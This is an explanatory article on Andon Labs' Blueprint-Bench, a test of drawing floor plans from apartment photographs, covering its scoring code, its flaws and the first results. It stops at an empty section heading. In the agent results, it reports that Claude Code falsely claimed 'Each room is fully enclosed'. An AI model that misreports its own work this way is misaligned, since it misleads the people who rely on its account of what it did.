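# Blueprint-Bench 2, Andon Labs' test of whether AI agents can draw floor plans from apartment photographs

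## What the test asks of an AI agent, and who made it

Blueprint-Bench 2 tests an AI agent's spatial reasoning, its ability to work out where things are, how large they are and how they connect. The agent receives about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment, with no map, and has to draw a floor plan showing the rooms, the doors between them and which rooms are larger than which. It does this for 50 apartments in turn. Andon Labs, the San Francisco company that made the test, gives its release date as May 2026 on the leaderboard page, *Blueprint-Bench 2*. *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, released in September 2025, and its first results. Some web pages wrongly present the test as one of reading architectural drawings.

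Blueprint-Bench 2 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, used to compare AI models. It tests agents, which are AI models that work in steps with tools, such as opening an image, running code and revising a file. A model without tools has to produce its whole answer in one pass. For the agents in the first version, Petersson and colleagues put the photographs in a folder on an isolated Linux system. They told the agent where the folder was, how the drawing had to look (black lines for walls, green for doors, a red dot in each room) and where to save the image. They let the agent choose its method. It can, for instance, write a short program that draws the lines, look at the result and correct it. The first version also admitted image generators and language models without tools. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that collects benchmark results,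 the second version is for agents only, and each agent keeps a notepad from one apartment to the next.

### What an agent has to infer

The agent first has to sort the photographs by room. Photographs of the same bedroom taken from the window and from the door may share only a lamp or the pattern of the floorboards, and an agent that misses this clue will draw two bedrooms instead of one. It may also mistake two similar bathrooms for the same room. Lukas Petersson, the chief executive of Andon Labs, said in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with two of the company's founders, that the agent has to stitch the images together by working out which room each one shows and from what angle.

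Doors are harder because the agent has to work out which rooms they connect, and a single photograph usually shows only one side. For example, one photograph might show a living room with an open door and a strip of blue tile beyond it, while another shows a blue-tiled kitchen with the arm of a sofa visible through a doorway. A person would conclude that both show the same doorway from opposite sides, so the kitchen opens off the living room, beyond whichever wall holds the door. A closed door gives less to go on, and often only elimination helps. If the hall has one unexplained door and the bathroom has no other visible entrance, that door probably leads to the bathroom. Not every closed door matters, because under the first version's drawing rules a walk-in closet counts as a room but the agent should ignore wardrobes.

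Size is also hard to judge from photographs. A wide-angle lens makes a small room look long, and a photographer standing in a corner can make a large one look cramped. People correct for this by using things whose size they roughly know, like a bed or a door frame, and by keeping the same scale from one picture to the next. One of the hosts on Latent Space complained of sending a model photographs of a room to plan a new layout and getting back a room twice as long as the real one.

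To compare a drawing with the real plan, Andon Labs reduces both to connectivity graphs, which have a point for each room and a link for each door between two rooms. For example, an apartment whose hall opens onto a living room, a bedroom and a bathroom, with a kitchen that opens only off the living room, has a graph with five points and four links. The graph doesn't record the shapes of rooms, so an agent would lose nothing by drawing an L-shaped kitchen as a square. But if the agent attached the kitchen to the hall, one of the four connections would be wrong, even though the drawing would still have five rooms and four doors and look like a sensible apartment. The graph comparison makes up most of the score, and Andon Labs identifies each room by its rank in size.

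A model trained on many floor plans can guess a decent one for a sensible-looking apartment without using the photographs, so Blueprint-Bench has two baselines, or reference scores, for comparison. For the random baseline, Petersson and colleagues had models draw typical floor plans without any photographs. Despite the name, these are educated guesses, and a scribble would score worse. A model that beats this baseline has probably extracted something from the pictures. The human baseline comes from human-drawn plans of 12 of the 50 apartments. The person worked under much the same conditions as an agent, using images in a computer folder and following the same drawing rules, and never walked through the rooms.

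### Andon Labs and its customers

Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded the company in 2023 under the name Vectorview, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, an entry in a conference directory. Axel Backlund joined later as a co-founder and is now chief technology officer. Fröberg stepped down as chief executive but kept shares. In the winter of 2024 the company went through the start-up program Y Combinator, whose *Andon Labs* profile shows a team of fewer than a dozen people.

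Backlund told Latent Space that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was one of Andon Labs' first customers, and that the early work consisted of unpublished evaluations of dangerous capabilities. According to Petersson, they built tests they believed in, put them on a server and let Anthropic use them for free, until Anthropic eventually decided they were worth paying for. The public benchmarks came later, starting in February 2025 with Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. The current range also includes Drone-Bench; Butter-Bench, which covers household errands by robot; and a contest described in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent businesses and compete for real profit.

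In the same interview, Backlund explained why a company so interested in shopkeeping tests AI on floor plans. He said that an AI system needs either robots or hired people to earn money in the physical world, and that spatial reasoning seems a reasonable precursor to robots that work. For now the company relies on hired people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that the agent running its San Francisco store had hired two full-time workers to handle operations there. The paper on the first version adds a safety reason, that dangerous uses of AI such as military robotics would also need spatial reasoning.

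Andon Labs' main customers are AI laboratories, according to AI Engineer, which draws on company sources, so the company ranks the models of firms that pay it or might. The founders named only Anthropic as a paying customer in the interview. It is less clear whether Google pays. BASIS, the co-host of a recruiting event for Andon Labs, says that Anthropic and Google use Vending-Bench at every major model release, but that does not necessarily mean both pay for it.

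The commercial tie seems unlikely to have led to outright favoritism in the rankings, since Epoch AI notes that the scoring is deterministic and that no language model acts as judge. For the first version, Petersson and colleagues also published the code behind their results and a sample of the apartments. Petersson has also criticized a customer's models publicly, saying in the podcast that worrying behavior on Vending-Bench was getting worse in successive Claude models while it improved in OpenAI's. However, he and his colleagues kept most of the apartments private so that nobody could tune a system to them, which means outsiders cannot rerun the whole test. Epoch AI's chart is not an independent check, because it takes its numbers from Andon Labs' own leaderboard.

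A subtler pressure affects which tests get published. In the same interview, Backlund advised other test builders that laboratories want evaluations that don't saturate easily and that separate models well, with the more advanced ones ranking higher. That makes commercial sense, but it gives a company in this business a reason to prefer tests on which newer models beat older ones. Newer models ranking higher is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a test measures what its name suggests.

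### Why the authors tested general models

Specialized software can already reconstruct rooms from photographs. Petersson and colleagues cite neural radiance fields, or NeRF, which reconstruct an indoor space in 3D from many pictures taken at different angles. A NeRF is a neural network fitted to a single scene that returns a color and a density for a given point in space and viewing direction. A program adds up those values along each line of sight to form a picture, compares it with the real photograph, and adjusts the network until the two match. A user can then view the scene from places where no camera stood. Other researchers have built AI systems specifically to produce floor plans.

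Andon Labs would have learned little from a high score by such a system, since it was designed for spatial work. The company wanted to test models that nobody had trained for the task, to get a sense of their general intelligence. The first model built on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, learned to translate. Later and much larger training runs produced abilities that no one had explicitly trained for. Andon Labs argues that as the range of those abilities grows, it makes more sense to test models on tasks far from their training.

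Petersson and colleagues describe the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, as one of the most popular tests of that kind. A model sees three pairs of grid patterns, each pair showing the same transformation, and then a fourth grid that it must transform by the same rule. A language model would meet neither the grids nor the puzzle in training. Petersson and colleagues admired ARC as one of the few benchmarks able to expose a blind spot, and asked whether they could expose another using material that models know well. Photographs of kitchens and bedrooms are very common in the training data of models that handle images, but they argued that the models aren't trained to turn a set of such photographs into a floor plan.

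The difference affects how to interpret a failure. A model that gets an ARC puzzle wrong may have missed the rule or misread the grid, and you can't tell which from the wrong answer alone. Misreading the input is a much less plausible explanation with photographs. If a model can describe each picture correctly but still puts the kitchen on the wrong side of the hall, it more likely failed to combine the pictures.

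I would qualify this reasoning because the output is less familiar to a model than the input. A language model has to express its plan as drawing code under strict formatting rules, so it could understand an apartment well and still draw it badly. Andon Labs recognized this difficulty and wrote that the benchmark should test spatial reasoning, not instruction following, but accepted strict rules to make scoring reliable.

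The claim that models do not train for this task also needs qualifying. The correct plans in the dataset are adapted from official floor plans in property listings, which commonly show a plan next to the photographs. If a model was trained on large parts of the web, its training data may well have included many such pairs, even if no developer set out to teach it to turn photographs into plans. Keeping the test apartments private guards against tuning to those answers, but developers can still train models on other apartments, which became an obvious thing to try once the benchmark was public.

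## September 2025: how the first version turned a drawing into a score

Petersson and colleagues submitted their paper on the first version to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They had hundreds of drawings to compare with the true floor plans, so they wrote ordinary image-processing code to do it. The code finds the rooms and doors in each drawing and measures how closely they match those of the real apartment. Unlike a person, it can't adjust to an unusual drawing, so every drawing had to follow a strict format.

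Petersson and colleagues asked for a picture rather than a written list of rooms and doors because they also wanted to compare language models with image generators, and both can produce pictures. The image generators drew theirs directly. The language models without tools wrote SVG, a text format that describes lines and shapes, and a program turned the text into an image. The researchers thought this comparison was overdue because companies were announcing image generators with very little numerical evidence of how intelligent they were. OpenAI's announcement of GPT Image, for example, included no graphs of results.

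### The apartments and their true plans

The 50 apartments come with roughly 1,000 photographs. The true plans came from property listings, whose floor plans usually show room names, furniture and arcs showing how doors open, so Andon Labs adapted each one to the plain format the agents had to use. The paper's acknowledgments list three people for annotating data, so people probably did at least part of this by hand.

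Outside developers could enter the first version by writing to Petersson and colleagues, who promised to add the results to the public leaderboard. Any script that turned a series of images into one image was eligible.

Andon Labs doesn't report how many rooms the apartments have, or whether the photographs show every room. Both affect what a score means. If no photograph shows a closet or the far end of a hall, an agent could reason perfectly and still miss a room. One wrong door also lowers the score more in a small apartment than in a large one, because the score depends mainly on the share of doors that are right.

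### Nine rules for a readable drawing

Most of the nine rules specify how the drawing looks. The black walls and green doors must be straight lines, 3 pixels wide, with the doors on top of the walls. The background must be completely white and not transparent, and the only colors allowed are pure red, black, white and green. Code that sorts pixels by color needs such strict rules because drawing programs often soften the edge of a line with in-between shades, and a gray pixel could be either wall or floor.

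The agent also has to leave out windows, furniture, exits and the arcs that architects use for door swings. Ignoring exits makes the task a little easier, since the agent doesn't have to work out where the front door is. It also means that every green line should have a room on both sides.

Other rules let the code tell the rooms apart. Walls or doors must completely enclose each room, and each enclosed area needs exactly one red dot, 10 by 10 pixels, in the middle. Any path from one dot to another must cross a black or green pixel. This mostly repeats the enclosure rule in terms of pixels, presumably because a gap in a wall does so much damage.

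The ninth rule, which counts walk-in closets but not wardrobes as rooms, is the only one that helps an agent decide what a room is. None of the rules covers a kitchen that is open to the living room. An agent could reasonably draw one large room or two rooms with a wide door, but only one of these will match the true plan.

### From pixels to a graph

The code first searches for the red dots in HSV, which describes colors by hue, saturation and brightness and so makes it easy to pick out one hue. It then traces the outline of each red patch and finds its center, which stands for a room.

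Next, the code makes a mask, a copy of the picture that marks black and green pixels as barriers and all others as open floor. Starting from a dot, a flood fill spreads from each pixel to its neighbors until barriers stop it in every direction, like the paint-bucket tool in drawing software. The pixels it reaches make up the room.

A person looking at the drawing might not notice a gap one pixel wide in a wall, but the flood fill leaks through it from one room into the next, and the code can no longer separate the two. If the gap is in an outer wall, the fill would spread across the white background, and the code could measure a small bathroom as the largest room in the apartment.

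Once the rooms are marked out, the code scans along the walls for green pixels. If it finds a stretch of green between the hall and the bathroom, for example, it links those two rooms. It also records each door's position and whether the door runs horizontally or vertically on the page.

Finally, the code counts the pixels in each room to get its area and numbers the rooms from largest to smallest, starting at 1. This number, the room's size rank, also serves as its name. The code does not identify which room is the kitchen, for example. It outputs a structured text file with the links between the numbered rooms, the position and direction of each door, and the size ranking.

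The true plan goes through the same steps, so the test compares two files of the same form. Size ranks show the order of the rooms by size but not how much they differ. If the hall should be slightly smaller than the kitchen, an agent that draws it slightly larger than the kitchen gets the same ranking as one that draws it 50% larger, as long as no other room's size falls in between.

### Six measures and their weights

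The raw score is a weighted average of six measures, each comparing one feature of the drawing with the true plan. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Petersson and colleagues call this average "normalized", but the normalized scores on the current leaderboard have been rescaled further.

Half of the weight goes to the Jaccard similarity of the links. This is the number of links that the drawing and the true plan share, divided by the number of different links found in either:

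Jaccard similarity = shared links / (shared links + missing links + extra links)

Jaccard similarity counts extra doors against the agent. Without that penalty, an agent could get full marks by drawing a door between every pair of rooms. An apartment with five rooms has ten possible pairs, so if four of them really connect, drawing all ten doors scores only 4/10.

The formula also penalizes some mistakes more than others. In an apartment with four true links, leaving one out gives 3/4 and adding one that doesn't exist gives 4/5. Attaching a room to the wrong neighbor gives 3/5, because the drawing then lacks a true link and contains a false one. In an apartment with nine links, the same mistake would give 8/10. Through this measure alone, it therefore lowers the raw score by 0.2 in the small apartment and 0.1 in the large one.

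Another 20% of the score depends on how many doors each room has. In graph theory, the number of links at a point is its degree, so the paper calls this measure degree correlation. The correlation is high if the rooms with many doors in the true plan also have many in the drawing, and negative if the pattern tends to reverse. It adds information that Jaccard similarity misses, because an agent might connect the hall to the wrong rooms but still recognize that the hall has most of the doors.

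The remaining 30% of the score comes from simpler comparisons. Graph density counts for 10%. It is the number of links divided by the number of possible links, so an apartment with five rooms and four doors has a density of 4/10. The number of rooms counts for another 10%, the number of doors for 5%, and the mix of horizontal and vertical doors for the last 5%.

These smaller measures overlap a lot. As long as no two doors join the same pair of rooms, a drawing with the right number of rooms and doors must also have the right density. The two counts are often related too. In an apartment with only one route between any two rooms, the number of doors is one less than the number of rooms. If an agent gets the number of rooms right in such an apartment and draws a plan without loops, it gets a quarter of the raw score even if it connects none of them correctly. A raw score therefore means little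 without the random baseline.

The measure of door direction could penalize an agent that understood the apartment fully, because interior photographs don't show which way up the true plan is on the page. If the agent drew the plan on its side, every horizontal door would become vertical, and the drawing could lose up to 5% of the score. Andon Labs says the second version fixes this by matching plans regardless of rotation or reflection. The other measures never had this problem, because turning or flipping a drawing doesn't change which rooms are linked or how they rank by size.

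### A wrong size can cost more than a wrong door

Because rooms are named by size rank, if an agent gets the size order wrong, some rooms get the wrong names, and doors it drew in the right places count as wrong connections. Petersson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

In the apartment described earlier, the hall opens onto every room except the kitchen, which opens only off the living room. Numbered from largest to smallest, the rooms are the living room (1), the bedroom (2), the kitchen (3), the hall (4) and the bathroom (5). The true links are therefore 1-4, 2-4, 4-5 and 1-3.

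Suppose one agent draws Plan A, which has every door in the right place but makes the hall slightly larger than the kitchen, so the hall becomes room 3 and the kitchen room 4. The door between the living room and the hall is now 1-3, the bedroom door 2-3, the bathroom door 3-5, and the kitchen door 1-4. Only 1-3 and 1-4 also appear in the true plan. Together, the two plans contain six different links, so the Jaccard similarity is 2/6, or 0.33.

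Even those two matches occur only because the living room happens to connect to both of the rooms that swapped names. In the true plan, 1-3 is the kitchen door and 1-4 is the door to the hall, while in Plan A they are reversed.

A second agent draws Plan B. It ranks the rooms correctly by size but puts the bathroom off the bedroom instead of the hall. Its links are 1-4, 2-4, 2-5 and 1-3. Three of these are correct, and Plan B and the correct plan together contain five different links, so the Jaccard similarity is 3/5.

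Petersson and colleagues made their code public, but their paper describes the degree measure only in words, and the page on the second version, where Andon Labs calls it degree similarity, doesn't give a formula either. The figures below assume that it is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two plans' lists of door counts, with negative results treated as 0. In order of size rank, the rooms of the true plan have 2, 1, 1, 3 and 1 doors. Those of Plan A have 2, 1, 3, 1 and 1, so the correlation is −0.25 and the score is 0. Those of Plan B have 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the score is about 0.61.

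Both plans have the right number of rooms and doors, and therefore the right density. The results below are for plans that also have the right mix of horizontal and vertical doors.

| Measure | Weight | Plan A: hall too large, doors right | Plan B: sizes right, bathroom door wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity of links | 50% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Doors per room | 20% | 0 | 0.61 |
| Graph density | 10% | 1 | 1 |
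| Number of rooms | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Number of doors | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Door direction | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| **Raw score** | | **0.47** | **0.72** |

Plan B scores much higher than Plan A, although only Plan B gets the connections between rooms wrong. Plan A would be more useful for finding your way around the apartment. It lost 0.53 points for a slight error in the size of one room, nearly twice as much as Plan B lost for putting the bathroom behind the bedroom.

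This result doesn't depend much on the assumption about degree. If the code ignored the names and compared only the sorted lists of door counts, Plan A would get full marks for that measure and a raw score of 0.67, still behind Plan B's 0.72. If the code kept the negative correlation instead of counting it as 0, Plan A would fall to 0.42.

### Which size mistakes matter

How much a size mistake lowers the score depends on which rooms are swapped in the ranking. In the same apartment, and with the same assumptions, swapping the living room and the bedroom gives a raw score of 0.74. Both rooms connect to the hall, so those two links just exchange names, and only the kitchen door is wrong. Swapping the bedroom and the kitchen gives 0.67. Swapping the hall with either of its neighbors in the ranking gives 0.47, because most of the doors are in the hall and their names all change.

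Some size mistakes don't lower the score. If an apartment has two bedrooms that both open only off the hall, an agent can draw the smaller one larger and keep full marks, because swapping their names leaves the set of links unchanged. None of the six measures compares room sizes directly, so size affects the score only through the names. The penalty for misjudging it can range from zero to more than half of the raw score.

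The size of a hall is also easy to misjudge, because halls are often long and narrow and seldom fit into one picture. In many apartments the hall is probably close in size to the kitchen or the bathroom, so a small error is enough to change their order. Petersson and colleagues don't report how often the models got the order wrong, but the person who drew the human baseline sometimes did, even though every connection in those plans was right.

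Missing a room can be worse, because every smaller room then moves up a rank. Suppose the agent draws the living room and kitchen of the example as one open space. The bedroom is still room 2, but the hall becomes 3 and the bathroom 4, so the links are 1-3, 2-3 and 3-4. Only 1-3 is also in the true plan, so the Jaccard similarity is 1/6. Even that match is accidental, because 1-3 in the true plan is the door between the living room and the kitchen, which the agent didn't draw. If the agent had left out the bathroom instead, the other rooms would have kept their numbers and the similarity would have been 3/4.

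It seems odd that overlooking the bathroom should lower the score so much less than treating an open kitchen as part of the living room. The drawing rules don't cover open kitchens, so two agents might understand the same apartment equally well, draw it differently, and get very different scores.

### What the score leaves out

The drawings contain no room labels and the score doesn't depend on room type, so an agent doesn't have to recognize a kitchen as a kitchen. Doing so probably helps, though, because a room's purpose is a clue to which other rooms it connects to.

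Room shapes don't affect the score either, as long as the rooms stay in the same order by size. The code records where along a wall each door is, but no measure uses that position.

The most surprising omission may be direction. If a kitchen lies to the left of the living room and an agent draws it to the right, the link between them is the same, so the agent could still earn a perfect score for connections. This is a serious gap for measuring the spatial reasoning a robot would need, since a robot has to know which way to turn as well as which room comes next.

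### The scoring methods that Andon Labs rejected

Petersson and colleagues first tried using language models for the extraction step. A language model could have labeled the rooms in words, so a hall drawn slightly too large would still have been identified as the hall. But the models were very poor at reading floor plans. They repeatedly reported that two adjacent rooms were connected when there was no door between them. They also often named the living room as the largest room when it wasn't. The team suspected that the models relied too heavily on assumptions about which type of room should be largest.

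That last fault would have been especially harmful in this benchmark, because a scorer biased by prior assumptions would favor drawings of typical apartments, whether or not they matched the photographs.

Language models have become much better since then. *SIM 2.0*, by Brhanemesqel and Manduchi, describes a system that uses Google's Gemini to extract connectivity graphs from floor plans. It samples Gemini 24 times for each plan and combines the results into one color-coded image, from which it gets the walls, the doors and finally the graph. The need for so many samples suggests that a single one still isn't reliable enough.

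Other work from 2026 also suggests that models struggle to interpret floor plans. Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *AECV-Bench*, thought it was still unclear whether models could reliably interpret architectural drawings. In one of their tests, models had to count the doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets on 120 floor plans. Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues (2026), in *FloorplanQA*, gave models floor plans as structured data, so they didn't have to read an image. The leading models could handle distances and angles in clean synthetic rooms, but they did sharply worse on real floor plans and failed at tasks such as calculating free floor area. Ordinary code was clearly the safer choice for scoring in 2025, and it has the lasting advantage of always giving the same drawing the same score.

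Andon Labs could perhaps have labeled rooms without a language model. If the rules had asked for a blue dot in the kitchen and a yellow one in the hall, the existing code could have read the room types from the colors. But this would have meant more rules to follow, and two bedrooms in the same apartment would have had the same name, a problem that size ranks avoid.

The second method Andon Labs tried was meant to account for shape. They sampled points along the walls of both plans, measured the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other plan, and averaged the distances in both directions. Two identical plans would have a distance of zero. However, the method penalized small mistakes harshly and unpredictably.

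If an agent draws the first room of a row too wide, all the rooms beyond it shift sideways, and their walls no longer line up with the true ones even if everything else is right. The nearest wall in the other plan may also belong to a different room, in which case the distance is small even though the two walls don't correspond. The method also needs both plans to have the same scale and orientation, and the photographs don't determine either exactly.

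Researchers who search large collections of floor plans for similar ones had often measured similarity by overlap, laying one plan over another and dividing the area that the rooms share by the total area they cover. *SSIG* (van Engelenburg, 2023) notes that overlap doesn't account for structure, and proposes combining it with graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes, such as adding or removing a room or a link, that would turn one graph into the other. Andon Labs used the graph alone in its first version, and according to Epoch AI the second version doesn't measure overlap either.

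Graph edit distance would have reversed the result of the worked example if the rooms had no names and the code could pair them in whatever way fitted best. Plan A would need no changes, since its graph has the same structure as the true one. Plan B would need two, removing the link between the bathroom and the bedroom and adding one between the bathroom and the hall. But without names, size would no longer affect the score, so Andon Labs would have had to add a separate measure for it. That might well have been a better design, because a mistake about size would then have carried a fixed and visible penalty. The paper doesn't mention trying it.

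### The case for strict rules

A drawing that breaks the rules can get a low score even if the agent understood the apartment. Petersson and colleagues accepted this because they thought reliable scoring was worth some loss of expressiveness, given what models could do at the time. They rejected the argument that a model deserves to lose points for ignoring instructions.

I find this mostly convincing. A looser format would have needed a language model to read the drawings, and the models available in 2025 reported doors that weren't there. But the rules are harder on image generators than on agents. An agent with tools can run a program to check its drawing for gaps and missing dots before submitting it, whereas an image generator gets one attempt and has little control over individual pixels. Comparisons between the two are therefore weaker evidence about spatial reasoning than comparisons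 between agents.

Blueprint-Bench claims that, among plans that follow the rules, similar ones will always score higher. This is true if "similar" means having the same links between rooms of the same size rank, which is how the code defines it. But it is false in the ordinary sense of the word, since Plan A resembles the real apartment more closely than Plan B and scores far lower.

Andon Labs wrote that if models started to get perfect scores, it might be better to switch to a scoring method that also considers the types and shapes of rooms. But for the second version, it lists the same six measures with the same weights.

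## September 2025: how the first models, agents and people did

In September 2025, most of the systems that Petersson and colleagues tested drew floor plans no better than guesses made without the photographs. Four language models did better than the guesses, but every system scored well below the person who drew the human baseline. The researchers concluded that they had found a blind spot in AI, though the scores partly reflected trouble with the drawing format. Later models have scored higher, and by late October 2026 the best of them had matched the human score.

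### How each kind of system drew its plans

The language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, received the photographs and the nine drawing rules and answered in SVG code. In SVG, a wall is a line between two points, and the models had to write the coordinates of both without seeing the resulting picture. If a model ended the top wall of a bedroom 300 pixels from the left edge and put the side wall at 305, the corner would have a gap that the flood fill could leak through.

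Image generators from OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the same photographs and rules and produced a picture directly, also in a single pass. Older image generators, such as OpenAI's DALL·E, learned to connect words with pictures from huge collections of captioned images, but struggled with complex instructions that required reasoning. Petersson and colleagues saw signs of more general intelligence in newer generators. Nano Banana, the nickname of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, could solve a geometry problem, and Qwen-Image relied on a language model capable of complex reasoning. The researchers wanted to compare image generators with the language models behind them because learning to make images might make a model more or less intelligent.

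The two agents were OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, running GPT-5, and Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, running Claude 4 Opus. Both could reopen any photograph and change their drawings. The researchers added them to test whether the other systems had done poorly because they had to produce each map all at once. The person who drew the human baseline had built up each map gradually while looking at more photographs. If having to draw everything at once was the obstacle, the agents should have done better.

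### Guesses made without photographs

The guesses in the random baseline came from both language models and image generators. A blind guess can score well by luck, although Petersson and colleagues called the baseline a worst case.

A model might guess that the five-room apartment from the scoring example has a hall that opens onto all four other rooms. If it happens to make the hall the fourth-largest room, three of its four links are correct and, under the same assumptions as before, its raw score is about 0.78, higher than Plan B's. If it makes the hall the third- or fifth-largest room, only one link is correct and the score drops to 0.37. Because luck can change the score this much, a result on one apartment is weak evidence of a model's skill, and judging that skill requires an average over many apartments.

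The researchers don't say which models drew the guesses, or how many each drew. This matters because a drawing that breaks the rules scores badly whether or not the model saw any photographs. If Nano Banana drew some of the guesses, the baseline would be lower than one made only from readable plans, and a model could beat it just by drawing neatly. It would have been better to compare each model with its own blind guesses, to control for drawing skill.

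### The scores

Petersson and colleagues averaged each system's scores over the apartments and repeated runs. They published the averages as charts and described the main differences in words.

| System | How it drew | Result against the random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 | SVG code, one pass | Statistically better |
| Claude 4 Opus | SVG code, one pass | Not statistically better |
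| GPT-4o | SVG code, one pass | Significantly worse than most other systems |
| GPT Image | Image, one pass | About level |
| Nano Banana | Image, one pass | Significantly worse than most other systems |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5 | Agent | Little gain from working as an agent |
| Claude Code with Claude 4 Opus | Agent | Not statistically better |

Generally stronger models did not reliably score higher. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, beat the baseline, while Claude 4 Opus did not.

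"Statistically better" means luck is an unlikely explanation for a model's lead, but the lead may still be small. The error bars on the charts show the standard deviation, which is how much the individual scores varied. If the apartments are independent, the uncertainty in an average over 50 of them is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 50, or about a seventh as large. A small lead can therefore be real even when the bars overlap heavily.

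GPT-4o and Nano Banana did badly because they broke the drawing rules. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, left some rooms without a dot, so the scoring code missed those rooms and ranked the smaller ones wrongly.

Nano Banana kept adding furniture, windows and other details that the rules prohibited. The scoring code could treat a black outline around a bed as a wall, making the bedroom measure too small, or count a red cushion as an extra room. Both models also drew doors incorrectly. If the code finds no green doors, the drawing gets no credit for links between rooms, even if the doorways are in the right places.

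Petersson and colleagues wrote in their summary of the results that image generators had particular trouble following instructions. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two generators, especially since GPT Image mostly followed the rules. GPT-4o also had trouble following instructions, so the problem wasn't limited to image generators.

Comparing image generators with their underlying language models didn't reveal much either. OpenAI announced GPT Image as "4o Image Generation", which suggests that it grew out of GPT-4o, although OpenAI hasn't published its design. GPT Image seems to have scored higher than GPT-4o, but its drawings were also far more readable, so we can't tell from the scores whether learning to make images had improved the model's spatial reasoning.

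### What the agents did with their tools

Petersson and colleagues also read the agents' logs, which record each step the agents took. Codex opened all the photographs with its image-viewing tool and then wrote a Python script that drew the floor plan. It submitted the plan without looking at it. Codex therefore worked much like a language model answering in one pass, except that it wrote Python instead of SVG.

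Claude Code did look at its drawings. Its first attempt was always much worse than what Codex produced, but it often noticed the problems and tried again. In the log the researchers reproduce, it found faults in the walls around the rooms and in the number of red dots, and revised the plan several times. It ended by saying "Each room is fully enclosed", but this was false, and a short program could have caught the error.

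The researchers concluded that agents able to refine their work did not do meaningfully better than models answering in one pass. But the logs show that Codex didn't refine anything, so the conclusion depends on Claude Code alone, and the model it was running hadn't beaten the baseline without tools either. GPT-5 might still have gained a lot from checking its drawings.

The faults Claude Code found in that log were also formatting faults. Closing a gap in a wall makes a plan readable but doesn't fix a kitchen attached to the wrong room. To fix that, an agent would have to go back to the photographs and check each doorway against its drawing. Petersson and colleagues don't describe either agent doing this, and they say the lack of improvement needs further investigation.

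### One person and 12 apartments

The human test covered 12 of the 50 apartments. The researchers expected a person to be able to do the task, but thought working from a few pictures would be much harder than walking around the apartment. Every model scored substantially lower than the person on the same 12 apartments, so an easier selection can't explain the human lead.

The person connected the rooms correctly in all 12 plans. Petersson and colleagues mentioned mistakes only in ranking the rooms by size, which also lowered the score for connections. They suspected that a different scoring method would have made the person's lead much larger.

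Andon Labs' current leaderboard lists the human baseline at 0.586, where a perfect plan scores 1. If that figure comes from the same drawings, the size ranking must account for most of the missing 0.414. A plan with every connection right also has the right number of rooms and doors, and therefore the right density, so the only other possible losses are from the direction of the doors, which has a weight of 5%, and errors in the drawing format.

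The human baseline is weak because the researchers describe only one person, and they don't say who it was, how long the drawings took or how they chose the apartments. Someone at Andon Labs who knew the rules well might do better than a newcomer, and an architect might do better still. With only 12 apartments, a single mistake like the hall in Plan A, which lowered the raw score by 0.53, would lower the average by more than 0.04.

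The finding about connections is more reliable than the score. One person got every connection right in 12 apartments, which shows that photographs like these usually contain the necessary information, so missing information is unlikely to be the main reason the models did badly.

### Weak spatial reasoning or bad drawing?

Petersson and colleagues compared the blind spot they had found to the one ARC exposed. But a model might have understood the apartments and failed only to draw them in the required format.

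The scoring code couldn't read GPT-4o's and Nano Banana's drawings properly, so their scores are almost no evidence about spatial reasoning. The same problem may explain part of Claude Code's low score, since some of its rooms had gaps in their walls.

GPT Image's low score is harder to blame on broken rules, because it mostly followed them and still scored no better than the blind guesses. Its occasional errors may have lowered the score, since one gap in a wall can merge two rooms. But if it had usually worked out the connections and sizes, its readable drawings should have lifted it above the baseline.

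Alternatively, the models may have connected the rooms correctly and lost their points on size. The researchers don't break the scores down by measure, so the published averages can't rule this out. But the person also made size mistakes and still finished far ahead on the same apartments. A model that scored so much lower with readable drawings must have connected rooms wrongly or judged their sizes considerably worse than the person did, and either would be a failure of spatial reasoning.

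GPT-5 also had trouble with spatial questions that didn't require a floor plan. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that it was good at some tasks but far from human level overall. It misjudged the true relative sizes of objects in some pictures and was not substantially better at this than OpenAI's earlier o3. It could recognize the visible blocks in a stack but failed to infer the hidden ones. Both weaknesses would hurt in Blueprint-Bench, where an agent has to compare rooms that appear at different distances and work out what lies behind a closed door. GPT-5's low score therefore probably didn't come from the drawing format alone.

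Still, format can greatly affect a spatial score. In *SpatialBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of small mazes given in a raw text encoding, but only 34% when the same kind of maze was given as a visual grid. That experiment varied the input format, though, while the objection to Blueprint-Bench is about the output format.

Models of the period were also weak at drawing. Gallagher (2026), who has a background in architecture, tested 13 models for *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* and reported that even in spring 2026 the strongest could produce only crude technical drawings. Blueprint-Bench requires much less than a set of construction documents. A model needs to draw only straight lines and dots, but it has to place them precisely, and the errors of GPT-4o and Claude Code show that even this was difficult.

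Two simple control experiments could have measured the effect of format, but Petersson and colleagues report neither. In the first, each model would get a written list of an apartment's rooms, their order by size and the doors between them, and would draw the plan under the same nine rules. Any points it lost would come from drawing, because the list would already contain everything it was supposed to work out from the photographs. In the second, the language models would write such a list from the photographs instead of drawing a plan, although this would leave out the image generators.

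Without such a control, the results support a weaker claim than the researchers made. The systems of September 2025 were bad at turning photographs into floor plans, and weak spatial reasoning was probably a large part of the reason for GPT Image and the better language models. But "blind spot" seems too strong for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, which beat the baseline. Unless they did so only by drawing more neatly than the models that scored below it, they had learned something about the apartments from the photographs.

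## May 2026: what the second version changed and first found

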